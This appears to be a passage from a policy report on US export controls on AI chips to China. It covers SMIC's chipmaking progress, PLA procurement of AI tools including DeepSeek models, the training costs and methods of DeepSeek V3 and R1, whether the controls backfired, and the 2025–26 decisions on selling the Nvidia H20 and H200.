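The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. BIS made this change because it had read credible reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It did not restrict renting chips over a network, but asked for comments on the issue.

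Companies had sent BIS many objections. One commenter wrote that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 rule, so smaller firms would either break it by accident or give up legal business. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. BIS denied that the rule was that hard to follow, but said it shared the concern about the United States acting alone.

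### Memory chips, then the whole world

AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. In December 2024 BIS restricted HBM sold separately from processors if its bandwidth exceeded 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, as every type then in production did. Two of the three big makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, so BIS again used its power over foreign-made goods. On the same day it restricted 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 organisations to the Entity List.

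The restriction on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was aimed at Chinese companies that could design an AI processor but could not get good enough memory for it. It came late. Reuters had reported in August 2024 that Huawei and Baidu were stockpiling Samsung's HBM in expectation of such a rule. BIS had given no notice of its 2022 controls in order to prevent this kind of stockpiling. The restriction also exempted memory already packaged with a processor that was legal to sell, so every H20 sold in China came with 96 gigabytes of HBM.

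In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration greatly expanded the controls with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide and sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies faced few limits, China and other countries under American arms embargoes were denied almost all access, and most of the rest got quotas. The standard national quota was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. The framework also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The chip rules applied worldwide because chips sold to any country could be smuggled to China. This meant rationing chips to many friendly countries to keep them from China, and Nvidia and several of those countries' governments objected.

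The Trump administration called the framework too bureaucratic and announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind it, two days before companies had to comply. The country-wide limits on China remained, as did another January 2025 rule, which required chip factories to presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted AI chip unless a trusted company vouched for it. BIS wrote that rule after TSMC discovered that it had been making parts of Huawei's AI processors for what appeared to be a different customer.

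### Huawei's phone

The first surprise under the controls came on 29 August 2023, when Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone without saying what processor was in it. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China at the time. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found that the phone contained a chip SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process. (The number names a manufacturing generation and no longer measures any part of the chip.) American rules should have made this very difficult. Since 2020 Huawei had been unable to order such chips from factories that used American tools, and SMIC had been unable to buy American equipment meant specifically for 10 nanometres and below.

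In July 2022, three months before the controls, TechInsights had already found a 7-nanometre-class SMIC chip in a cryptocurrency mining machine. People were surprised that SMIC could now use this technology to make a complex processor in large enough numbers for a leading phone, without an EUV machine.

China was still behind its rivals. TSMC had been mass-producing 7-nanometre chips since 2018, and it had used a better, 5-nanometre process to make the processor in Huawei's 2020 flagship phone. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that SMIC charged 40–50% more than TSMC for comparable chips and that the share of its chips that worked was less than a third of TSMC's.

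Success with a phone chip also doesn't carry over easily to AI chips, which are much bigger. In a simple model of manufacturing, the share of chips without a defect is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the chip. With half a defect per square centimetre, a figure chosen for illustration, 59% of phone chips the size of Huawei's (about 107 square millimetres) would have no defects, compared with fewer than 2% of chips the size of an A100. Manufacturers can rescue many flawed chips by switching off the bad sections, so the real gap is smaller, but a factory that is good enough for phone chips may still be poor at making AI chips.

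People on every side read Huawei's phone as support for their existing views. Mike Gallagher, then the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, said SMIC had probably broken American rules and called for an end to all technology exports to SMIC and Huawei. Chinese state media said the sanctions had failed. Raimondo told Congress that she was upset by the timing but had seen no evidence that China could make such chips "at scale". Huawei soon sold millions of the phones, which suggested that China could make phone chips at scale.

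The phone was poor evidence about the October 2022 rule. SMIC had its process working before the rule existed, and it used lithography machines that ASML could legally sell to China at the time. If anything, the phone was evidence about the narrower controls of 2019 and 2020, which had set Huawei back a manufacturing generation and about three years without stopping it.

### Chinese chipmaking tools in 2026

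SMIC's difficulty comes from optics. The smallest feature that a lithography machine can print in one pass is roughly

k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the machine can focus, and k depends on the process and is about 0.3 at best. ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres with an aperture of 1.35, which gives about 43 nanometres. EUV machines use 13.5 nanometres and 0.33, which gives about 12. The finest wires in a 7-nanometre chip are around 20 nanometres wide, which is why a factory with DUV machines needs several passes. Each one adds a chance of misalignment, and the next generation needs more of them.

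SMIC has continued to improve its manufacturing despite the controls. In December 2025 TechInsights reported that Huawei's newest phone processor was made with an improved SMIC process, which packed transistors more densely than SMIC's 7-nanometre process but much less densely than TSMC's 5-nanometre one. TSMC had been selling 5-nanometre chips since 2020 and was by then starting production at 2 nanometres.

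The 2022 controls left a large trade in chipmaking tools untouched. China bought almost $50 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, more than any other country, according to the industry association SEMI. Much of it was for older chips, but many machines can make both older and advanced chips, and the American catch-all rule depends on what the seller knows about the factory. Japan and the Netherlands, which make many of the best tools, also did not bring in matching limits until the second half of 2023, and the Dutch company ASML could ship some of its better DUV machines until the end of that year.

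Chinese toolmakers have improved unevenly. Naura and AMEC sell competitive machines for etching and depositing films, but Chinese lithography is much weaker. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing a Chinese-made DUV machine, a type it had always bought from ASML. In December Reuters reported that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers. China had wanted self-sufficiency in chips long before 2022, but its factories had usually preferred foreign tools when they could get them, and the controls weakened that preference.

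Reuters reported in the same month that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype EUV machine early in 2025. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. Glass absorbs EUV, so the machine must steer the light with extremely precise mirrors, and the team was having trouble matching those that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In 2026, the factories making China's most advanced chips still rely mainly on DUV machines that ASML has already delivered, and those machines need spare parts and regular servicing.

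## What the Chinese military buys from the AI industry

The military case for chip controls assumes that China's commercial progress in AI becomes military power. Some of the best public evidence on this comes from the PLA's requests for proposals, in which a unit describes something it wants and invites companies to bid. Three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 for *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026).

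A procurement request shows that someone in the PLA wanted something. There is much less public evidence about whether a company delivered it, whether it passed a trial, and whether troops now rely on it.

### "Intelligentised" warfare

Chinese doctrine describes military modernisation as a move from mechanisation (better machines) to informatisation (networks and data) and then to intelligentisation, which means using AI and similar technologies throughout the force. The PLA is now working on the last two at the same time. It expects the side with better information to win, and it plans to paralyse an enemy by striking the sensors, command posts and communication links that let its forces work together. AI would help the PLA find those weak points by searching far more data than staff officers could read.

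According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA's leaders also doubt their own officers' judgement and hope to compensate with software that recommends decisions.

### What the requests ask for

The CSET researchers used keywords and an OpenAI language model to pick the AI-related notices out of a larger collection. The model also translated the notices, and the researchers then read a large subset themselves. Their study focuses on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting, and leaves most requests for robots, vehicles and chips to later papers.

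Several units wanted software to predict unrest or political crises from news, social media and business data. One asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another wanted an "intelligent deepfake system" that could draw on material in at least ten languages. Some requests were more routine, such as a tool to search phones for payments that suggested gambling.

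Many requests concerned finding ships and submarines, an area where the United States has an advantage. Units asked for AI that could recognise a submarine from sonar recordings. They also asked for records of ordinary ocean noise, salinity and temperature. Some of this data would be needed before a detection system could work, because a program must learn what the sea normally sounds like to notice something odd. Most targeting requests overall dealt with locating and tracking objects, and a few with assessing damage after a strike.

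Budgets were mostly small and deadlines were often only three to six months, which suggests the projects were experimental. The researchers found no requests for major weapons. They did not count requests by purpose, because many were too vague or covered several tasks. They also included some cyber and space projects that may not have involved AI. Other scholars will have trouble checking the work, since the notices are no longer online and the study doesn't cite them individually.

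The sample also over-represents the modest products that companies outside the traditional defence industry can supply, because the PLA published these notices largely to reach such companies. It includes no classified programmes. Public tenders therefore reflect the PLA's everyday interests reasonably well, but they are poor evidence of whether China is making the hidden leap that most worries US policymakers.

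### DeepSeek and Nvidia in the tenders

Later notices name particular models and chips. The examples below come from *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* by McFaul and Bresnick.

| Date | What a PLA unit requested | Model or chip named |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10 million core hours on a supercomputer cluster | Nvidia V100 or A100 |
| March 2025 | A cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions | DeepSeek and other large models |
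| May 2025 | Equipment for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | 16 Nvidia H100s, to run DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B |
| July 2025 | A server for simulating a "demonstration and verification system" | Nvidia H20 |
| August 2025 | Translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek |

The PLA's March 2025 notice came only about two months after DeepSeek released R1, but the quantities it requested were small. Ten million core hours would keep about 1,140 processor cores busy for a year, roughly the number in nine modern servers, though the notice also required access to Nvidia's graphics chips.

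McFaul and Bresnick have found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware in PLA tenders from 2023 to 2026, although Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips, for security reasons. Many other tenders require Chinese technology, so Huang may be right that the PLA would prefer not to use American chips, but wrong about whether it tries to buy them. The tenders don't show how many American chips the PLA has.

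Claims about use often go further than this evidence supports. McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA is "actively adopting" commercial language models, but acknowledge that tenders cannot support comprehensive claims about adoption. Two House committees published a joint report in November 2026. ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) presents it as proof that the PLA uses DeepSeek and Qwen in cyber exercises, but the procurement records the article cites show that the military *sought* servers able to run them. The article also describes PLA interest in using Chinese models to write software on isolated networks and to produce medical records.

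DeepSeek may have got furthest in military medicine. Its models are part of the PLA's effort to modernise its healthcare, according to The Cipher Brief, which cites the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. In *Red Lines*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) writes that "surveillance operators" integrated R1 quickly, as did the PLA and industrial firms. The CSET tenders also show a link between the army and police. One unit wanted visitor terminals that could exchange data with the police's mobile network, and another wanted portable deepfake equipment for Tibet.

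### How well military-civil fusion works

BIS based its case for country-wide controls on military-civil fusion, which China made a national priority in 2017. Its AI plan that year called for technology to move in both directions between civilian and military research. The PLA needs civilian help because the state conglomerates that build its ships and missiles have struggled with AI.

CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* looked at contracts, which are better evidence than requests. It found 2,857 notices of AI-related awards in 2023 and 2024, spread over 1,560 organisations, an average of fewer than two each. Remler notes that 70% of the winners were companies that reported no state ownership and came from outside the traditional defence industry. That is a wide supplier base, but the figure counts organisations rather than money, so a business that sold the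 PLA one server counts the same as a conglomerate with dozens of contracts.

People who study fusion disagree mostly about how much friction remains. Remler accepts that friction slows adoption but argues that no Chinese company has the legal grounds or political room to refuse the party. But compelling a company doesn't ensure that its product works, and the PLA creates some of the obstacles itself. Many of its requests require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out new firms. Fusion has clearly succeeded in shipbuilding. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told senators in April 2026 that it had given China much more naval shipbuilding capacity. A welder can move from a tanker to a destroyer fairly easily, but an AI company that wants to improve submarine detection needs secret recordings that the navy may not want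 to share.

The PLA hardly needs military-civil fusion to get language models. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their models' weights, so a unit can download a model without asking anyone and may only need to pay a contractor to install it. DeepSeek's name in a tender therefore isn't evidence that DeepSeek works with the PLA. Direct contact would be stronger evidence. The House committees reported that people linked to a PLA cyber-intelligence unit had repeatedly visited Zhipu's headquarters, most recently in August 2026, but what they discussed is not public.

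### Which military uses need large chips

Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a House committee in January 2026 that Nvidia's H200 would help China with nuclear weapons, drones, electronic warfare, precision strikes, command networks and other uses (FDD, 2026). These uses need very different amounts of computing, so a chip limit could greatly affect some while barely affecting others.

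**Drones** have too little space and power to run a large model on board, and a connection to a distant data centre is too slow for a weapon in flight and vulnerable to jamming. They therefore carry small models, often for recognising images, on small chips. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a palm-sized module for robots, has a TPP of about 1,100, below the 2023 rule's lowest threshold of 1,600. Limits on large chips would barely slow this work directly.

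They might slow it indirectly, because engineers can make small models out of large ones. One method, quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits, so a model with 7 billion weights shrinks from 14 gigabytes at 16 bits to 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Another, distillation, trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, in this case the developer's own. Remler expects such techniques to bring more advanced AI to the battlefield. But a drone that has to spot vehicles probably gains more from thousands of good aerial photographs than from a better language model.

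China showed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft at a parade in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A parade can't show how well such machines fly or fight without a human operator. Beihang University, a PLA research partner, has filed patents for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms make decisions. Paparo testified that China wants to build a drone force to lead an assault, though he thought cheap drones would favour the defender if both sides used them fully.

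**Planning and intelligence analysis** suit large models better, because staff officers can wait a few seconds for an answer. These uses were also Paparo's main worry about AI. Asked about H200 sales, he called his own command "an AI-powered headquarters" and said he had deep concerns about anything that would help China build a better one (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). He also said that China had studied how American forces made decisions in the Iran war (The Washington Times, 2026). In his answer on chips, he warned about the future but described no Chinese system already in service. His written statement, *U.S. Indo-Pacific Command Posture* (Paparo, 2026), describes AI as part of a "mega-trend" towards faster decisions in war, but its passage on China lists missiles, nuclear forces, space and cyber capabilities without mentioning AI.

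A headquarters needs few chips to run a large model. The 16 H100s in the May 2025 request have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for the full version of R1, whose 671 billion weights take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. If, for illustration, 500 PLA headquarters and units each had 16 H100s, the total would be 8,000 chips, about a sixth of what the Biden administration's abandoned framework would have allowed a single middle-tier country.

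Mulvenon (2025) gives a reason to think this estimate is far too low. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the PLA is building its whole command system around AI, which will require "vast amounts" of chips and data centres. If software has to analyse every radar, satellite and drone feed around the clock, the demand for chips depends on the number of sensors, not the number of officers asking questions. Public tenders can't show how large this demand is, because the largest command systems are the most likely to be classified.

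Chip limits could still affect the quality of the models the PLA runs. Training a frontier model takes far more chips than running one, and McFaul and Bresnick argue that since Chinese companies build the country's best models, slowing the companies will slow the PLA too. But armed forces take years to absorb AI, as The Cipher Brief points out, so a model that arrives six months late may make little difference to a headquarters that needs three years to learn to use it. Offensive cyber operations are a likely exception, since a stronger model can help an attacker almost at once.

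**Weapons design** relies heavily on 64-bit physics simulations, and AI chips vary widely in how fast they run them. The H20 performs only about one trillion 64-bit operations a second, less than 2% of the H100's speed, so the PLA unit that wanted an H20 server probably wanted it for another kind of simulation. China also makes its own supercomputer processors. The United States blocked Intel chips for the Tianhe-2 in 2015, and a year later China had the world's fastest supercomputer, built with Chinese processors.

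AI chips could help more when designers train a neural network to approximate a slow simulation, then use the network to screen thousands of shapes. The May 2025 request may have been for similar work, since electromagnetic and infrared modelling can predict how an object shows up on radar and heat sensors. But a design team is small and can let a calculation run for weeks. With too few chips, the team would test fewer ideas, and a few hundred smuggled chips might end the shortage.

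### Would the PLA do better with more chips?

Sceptics of the controls argue that the PLA has bigger problems than chips, and Chinese military writers have admitted to some of them. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviewed 59 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022 by officers, defence engineers and academics. Many of the writers worried that the PLA was behind the American military in developing and fielding AI.

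One problem is a lack of data. China last fought a major war in 1979, so it has few recent combat records to train models on, and the requests for ocean measurements suggest that even its peacetime data has gaps. Another problem is integration, because a model that summarises radar reports is of little use if the radar, the ship and the missile battery store their data in different formats. American experience supports the sceptics. The Pentagon has had access to the best models in the world, but Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is turning a prototype into something troops trust.

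Command may be harder to fix. The Washington Times (2026), citing testimony by a Defense Intelligence Agency official, reported that Chinese leaders remain unsure the PLA could take Taiwan and hold off an American intervention. Commanders who have never fought a modern war have little basis for knowing when to overrule a machine. If the PLA buys decision software because it distrusts its officers, it will still rely on them to judge whether the software is wrong.

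There are good replies to this argument. The Chinese articles predate DeepSeek, and most predate ChatGPT. Officers who want money for AI also have a reason to stress how far behind they are. Remler regards the remaining obstacles as engineering and bureaucratic problems that the PLA can solve. Better models may help solve them by writing the software that connects old systems, and the PLA has explored using Chinese models for programming. If so, chips and integration aren't really separate constraints.

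The most recent official warning also suggests that integration is moving quickly. In December 2026 Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, said that China was adding AI to the networks linking its sensors and weapons at "a lot faster pace than we could have imagined" (Trevithick 2026, *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks*). Rounds said officials had known about the work, so the surprise, as in 2021, was about timing. Outsiders can't check the claim, but if it is right, the PLA sped up during a year when Chinese companies were still short of the best chips. That would count against the sceptics on integration but support their view that chips were not the PLA's main constraint.

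## DeepSeek R1 and the question whether controls backfire

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, which began as a hedge-fund manager's side project, released its R1 model with open weights. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. In DeepSeek's own tests, published in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 American high-school mathematics contest, against 79.2% for o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model. It did worse than o1 on short factual questions, getting 30.1% right against 47.0%. American chip controls had been in place for 27 months when R1 was released. Some people concluded that the controls had failed, and others that they had made Chinese engineers better.

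### Who was surprised

DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's App Store, NBC DFW reported. The week after the release, Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, the largest such loss in American history, according to Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025). Investors seem to have reasoned that if a company could train a good model for about $6 million, the industry would need far fewer chips. The conventional wisdom in Washington had been that China was years behind, partly because of the controls, according to City Journal's *U.S. Companies Are Helping China Win the AI Race* (2025).

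People who followed DeepSeek's papers had less reason to be surprised. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which it had published in December 2024 along with the famous cost figure. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from the week after R1, Amodei called V3 "the real innovation" and wrote that Anthropic had noticed it a month earlier. He suspected that R1 drew more attention because it showed users its reasoning, which OpenAI had hidden in o1. Amodei was writing after the event, like the officials who said in late 2021 that the hypersonic test had not surprised them, but anyone could have read the V3 paper in December.

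### The $6 million figure

The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and covers V3, not R1. DeepSeek counted GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for China with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek later made the same calculation for R1.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
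|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1: all stages | 147,000 | $0.294 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.870 million |

The reported GPU-hours are believable. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight in use for each token (a word or piece of a word). V3 uses 37 billion weights at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish within the reported GPU-hours, each chip had to average about 340 trillion operations a second, an unremarkable rate that is roughly a sixth of its top 8-bit speed. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas and gets a similar figure of about 2.5 million GPU-hours.

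The figure is misleading mainly because it leaves out salaries, the purchase of the chips and, as DeepSeek said plainly, earlier research and test runs. Amodei cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. At that price, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have cost about $41 million. If the reports were right, the final run used a tiny part of DeepSeek's computing capacity, since 50,000 chips could supply V3's GPU-hours in less than two and a half days.

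Headlines also wrongly compared DeepSeek's $6 million with the billions that American companies spend in total. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he considered the better model, had cost "a few $10M's" to train, which is probably less than ten times DeepSeek's figure.

### What DeepSeek's engineers did

Most of V3's saving came from a design called a **mixture of experts**. The model consists of many small networks, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, while Meta's Llama 3.1 uses all 405 billion of its weights. Training Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million GPU-hours, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), about 11 times as many as training V3. Llama 3.1 also uses about 11 times as many weights per token, and the two models trained on similar amounts of text, so this design can explain nearly the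 whole difference.

DeepSeek also reduced the amount of memory V3 needs. As a model writes, it stores information about every earlier token so that it can refer back to it, and in a long conversation this information can fill much of a chip's memory. V3 stores a compressed version and rebuilds the details when it needs them. To speed up training, DeepSeek did much of it with 8-bit numbers, which chips can process about twice as fast as the usual 16-bit ones.

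The method with the clearest connection to American policy compensated for the H800's slow links by letting chips exchange results while they calculated. To do this, DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data, which left fewer for calculation.

R1 added **reinforcement learning**, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever worked. In the main stage, the model wrote 16 answers to each question and a program checked them. Each answer's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 were right, each right answer would score about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training would make the right ones more likely. Because answers are compared with each other, there is no need to train a second model to judge them. A version of R1 trained only this way went from 15.6%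 to 77.9% on the mathematics contest.

Scarcity doesn't explain all of this. Google researchers were building very large mixture-of-experts models by 2021, and using less memory saves money for any company. The communication work is the best example of a method that the controls prompted, but it mostly compensated for limits the controls had imposed, so a company with H100s would have gained much less from it.

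### Two readings

Critics of the controls made two claims. The modest one is that the controls did not stop China from building a nearly leading model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* supports this, concluding that even the most effective hardware controls cannot completely halt progress. That is true, but Jake Sullivan had asked only for a large lead. The bolder claim is that the controls made China progress *faster*. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published nine days after R1, suggested that this might be happening, as Chinese engineers found ways to use limited compute more efficiently.

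Amodei answered that AI companies regularly find ways to train the same model with less compute. They spend the savings on better models, so more efficient methods make each chip more valuable. He guessed that the cost of a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. V3 was also worse than the leading American models of a year earlier, by a factor he put at two, so it should have cost about an eighth as much as they did. By his reckoning it cost more than that.

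This calculation depends heavily on the fourfold guess. The only published rate Amodei gave was 1.68-fold a year, from a 2020 paper by his own team. That figure excluded better hardware, and he thought progress had sped up since. At that rate, V3 should have cost a bit less than a third as much as its American rivals. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, an illustrative figure, V3 cost less than a fifth as much and beat the trend.

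Amodei also argued that the controls could never have kept a few tens of thousands of chips out of China, but might keep out the millions he expected the most powerful models to need. DeepSeek reportedly had a mix of H800s that were probably shipped before the October 2023 revision, H20s that were still legal, and some H100s that must have been smuggled. Nvidia, however, said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls.

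Amodei also wrote that DeepSeek's resources were not much smaller than those of American companies. But DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem, and that money never had been. If Amodei was right, R1 can't show that shortages make engineers more inventive, because DeepSeek faced little shortage. If Liang was right, the controls were already hurting DeepSeek, although they may also have made its engineers more inventive. DeepSeek's later models are a better test, because it built them after the United States had closed some of the gaps in the controls.

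### DeepSeek after R1

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, compared three DeepSeek models, including R1, with four American ones. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every test and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. DeepSeek was known for being cheap, but on these tests one American model cost 35% less to use for similar results. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, and the commerce secretary used the results to declare that "American AI dominates". Prices to users are also a poor guide to the cost of training. Still, any efficiency lead DeepSeek had in January seems to have been short-lived.

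DeepSeek was slow to release its next big model. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei chips, as Chinese officials had urged, but had gone back to Nvidia chips after repeated technical failures. Beijing's pressure to use Huawei chips was therefore responsible for part of the delay. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), published that December, DeepSeek wrote that its model knew less about the world than leading closed models "due to fewer total training FLOPs", meaning fewer computing operations during training. The company planned to fix this with more compute.

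V4 followed in April 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger version uses 49 billion weights at a time and trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, training it took about three times as many operations as training V3, a modest increase for 16 months. DeepSeek had again made large savings. With very long documents, V4 needed 27% of the operations per token and a tenth of the memory for notes that V3.2 needed. Yet DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the best models in reasoning, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put it about eight months behind overall.

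By 2026 the shortage was most visible in running models for users. DeepSeek charged up to 12 times as much for the larger version of V4 as for the smaller one and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity", Baptista reported for Reuters. An October update to a newer model, V4.1 Flash, cut the cost of a typical task from 3.3 yuan to 1.3, according to Huxiu's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026). A month later DeepSeek was nevertheless restricting long chats (TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026)).

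Bigger companies had similar trouble. Tencent's capital spending in the first nine months of 2026 nearly equalled its total for the previous three years, but its president said that limited compute would delay its next model, according to 21st Century Business Herald's *算力告急！腾讯、阿里、字节、DeepSeek密集出招* (2026). Alibaba's chief executive expected two more years of shortage. Some of the shortage would have happened without controls, because demand for AI chips has outrun supply elsewhere too. But the shortage is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese companies had learned to do without the chips.

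### Can better algorithms replace compute?

A company's effective compute is roughly its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Suppose an American company has ten times as many chips as a Chinese one, and the Chinese company invents a method that triples what each chip can do. The American advantage falls from tenfold to about 3.3-fold. If the American company then adopts the method, its advantage returns to tenfold, because a method that both companies use doesn't change the ratio between them.

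The ratio is not always what matters, though. If a certain level of ability is enough to write a dangerous cyberattack, better methods steadily reduce the number of chips needed to reach it. If a company has 1/k of its rival's chips and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, it reaches the same level later by

log k ÷ log g years

If a company has a tenth of the chips, learns every new method at once and never gets another chip, the delay is about 20 months at Amodei's fourfold annual rate of progress and almost four and a half years at a 1.68-fold rate. This is awkward for Amodei's case, because the fast progress that makes V3 look routine also shortens the delay that chip controls can cause. Slower progress would make the controls more effective, but V3 would then look like a real breakthrough.

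Finding new methods also takes compute. Engineers usually test an idea by training models with and without it, and many ideas fail. DeepSeek's $6 million figure excludes this kind of work. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, argues that better algorithms are "a function and a multiplier of compute" and cannot replace it, since a company with more chips can run more experiments. The advantage should grow as AI systems do more of the research themselves. Anthropic wants tighter controls and competes with DeepSeek, but its argument is sound. It is also limited, because some experiments are small. DeepSeek first tried R1's training on a model with 30 billion weights, using older A100 chips, before moving to one more than 20 times as large.

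Copying a method costs far less than discovering it. DeepSeek published its methods in detail, so American companies could use them on larger clusters. Leading American companies publish much less, so Chinese developers have to rediscover their methods, hire people who know them, or learn from the models' outputs through distillation. On published research alone, the United States probably gained more from DeepSeek's inventions than DeepSeek gained from American ones. Beijing could change this by telling its companies to stop publishing.

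### What would show that controls had sped China up

Whether the controls backfired depends on how China would have done if it could have bought all the chips it wanted, which nobody can observe. If the controls left a company with a third of the compute it would otherwise have had, the methods it invented *because of* the shortage would have to make its chips more than three times as productive for the controls to have backfired. Methods it would have found anyway don't count, nor do methods that only make up for slower chips. To shrink the American lead, the methods would also have to remain unavailable to American developers for some time.

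Comparing Chinese companies with each other would help show whether export controls backfire. If those with the fewest chips kept overtaking those with more, and their methods explained why, the case for a backfire would be much stronger. A slowdown in Chinese research after a large, legal supply of chips arrived would also strengthen it. DeepSeek alone can't settle the question, since a single talented team may succeed for reasons that have nothing to do with chips.

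Companies' choices so far are also evidence against a backfire. DeepSeek has responded to the compute shortage by looking for more compute as well as by economizing. Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" and is instead helping Huawei make its chips usable. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027 (Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). If that works, the controls may have sped up Chinese chipmaking, which is a separate argument from the one about algorithms. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek calls the plan its biggest gamble and doesn't expect the full results until 2028.

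## The decisions to sell Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China

Chinese companies' shortage of compute depends partly on which chips the US government lets Nvidia sell them, and the Trump administration changed that policy more than once in 2025 and 2026. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just under the 2023 export thresholds, but officials said Chinese buyers might use it in supercomputers. The new requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, which the thresholds had not covered. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and supplies it could no longer use.

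By mid-July the administration was promising Nvidia the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology, while withholding better chips. In August Trump announced that, in return for the licences, Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales, down from the 20% he said he had first asked for. The legal basis was doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids charging a fee for a licence application. At the end of August the government had still not published a rule for collecting the money.

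Just after Washington allowed the sales, Chinese officials pressed companies not to buy the H20. China's internet regulator also summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip, which Nvidia denied. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had offended senior Chinese leaders. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter when the block began.

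### The H200 and its conditions

Trump met Xi in South Korea at the end of October 2025. According to ABC News, he said afterwards that they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips but not Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced generation. On 8 December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, one generation older, to approved Chinese customers if the US government got a 25% cut.

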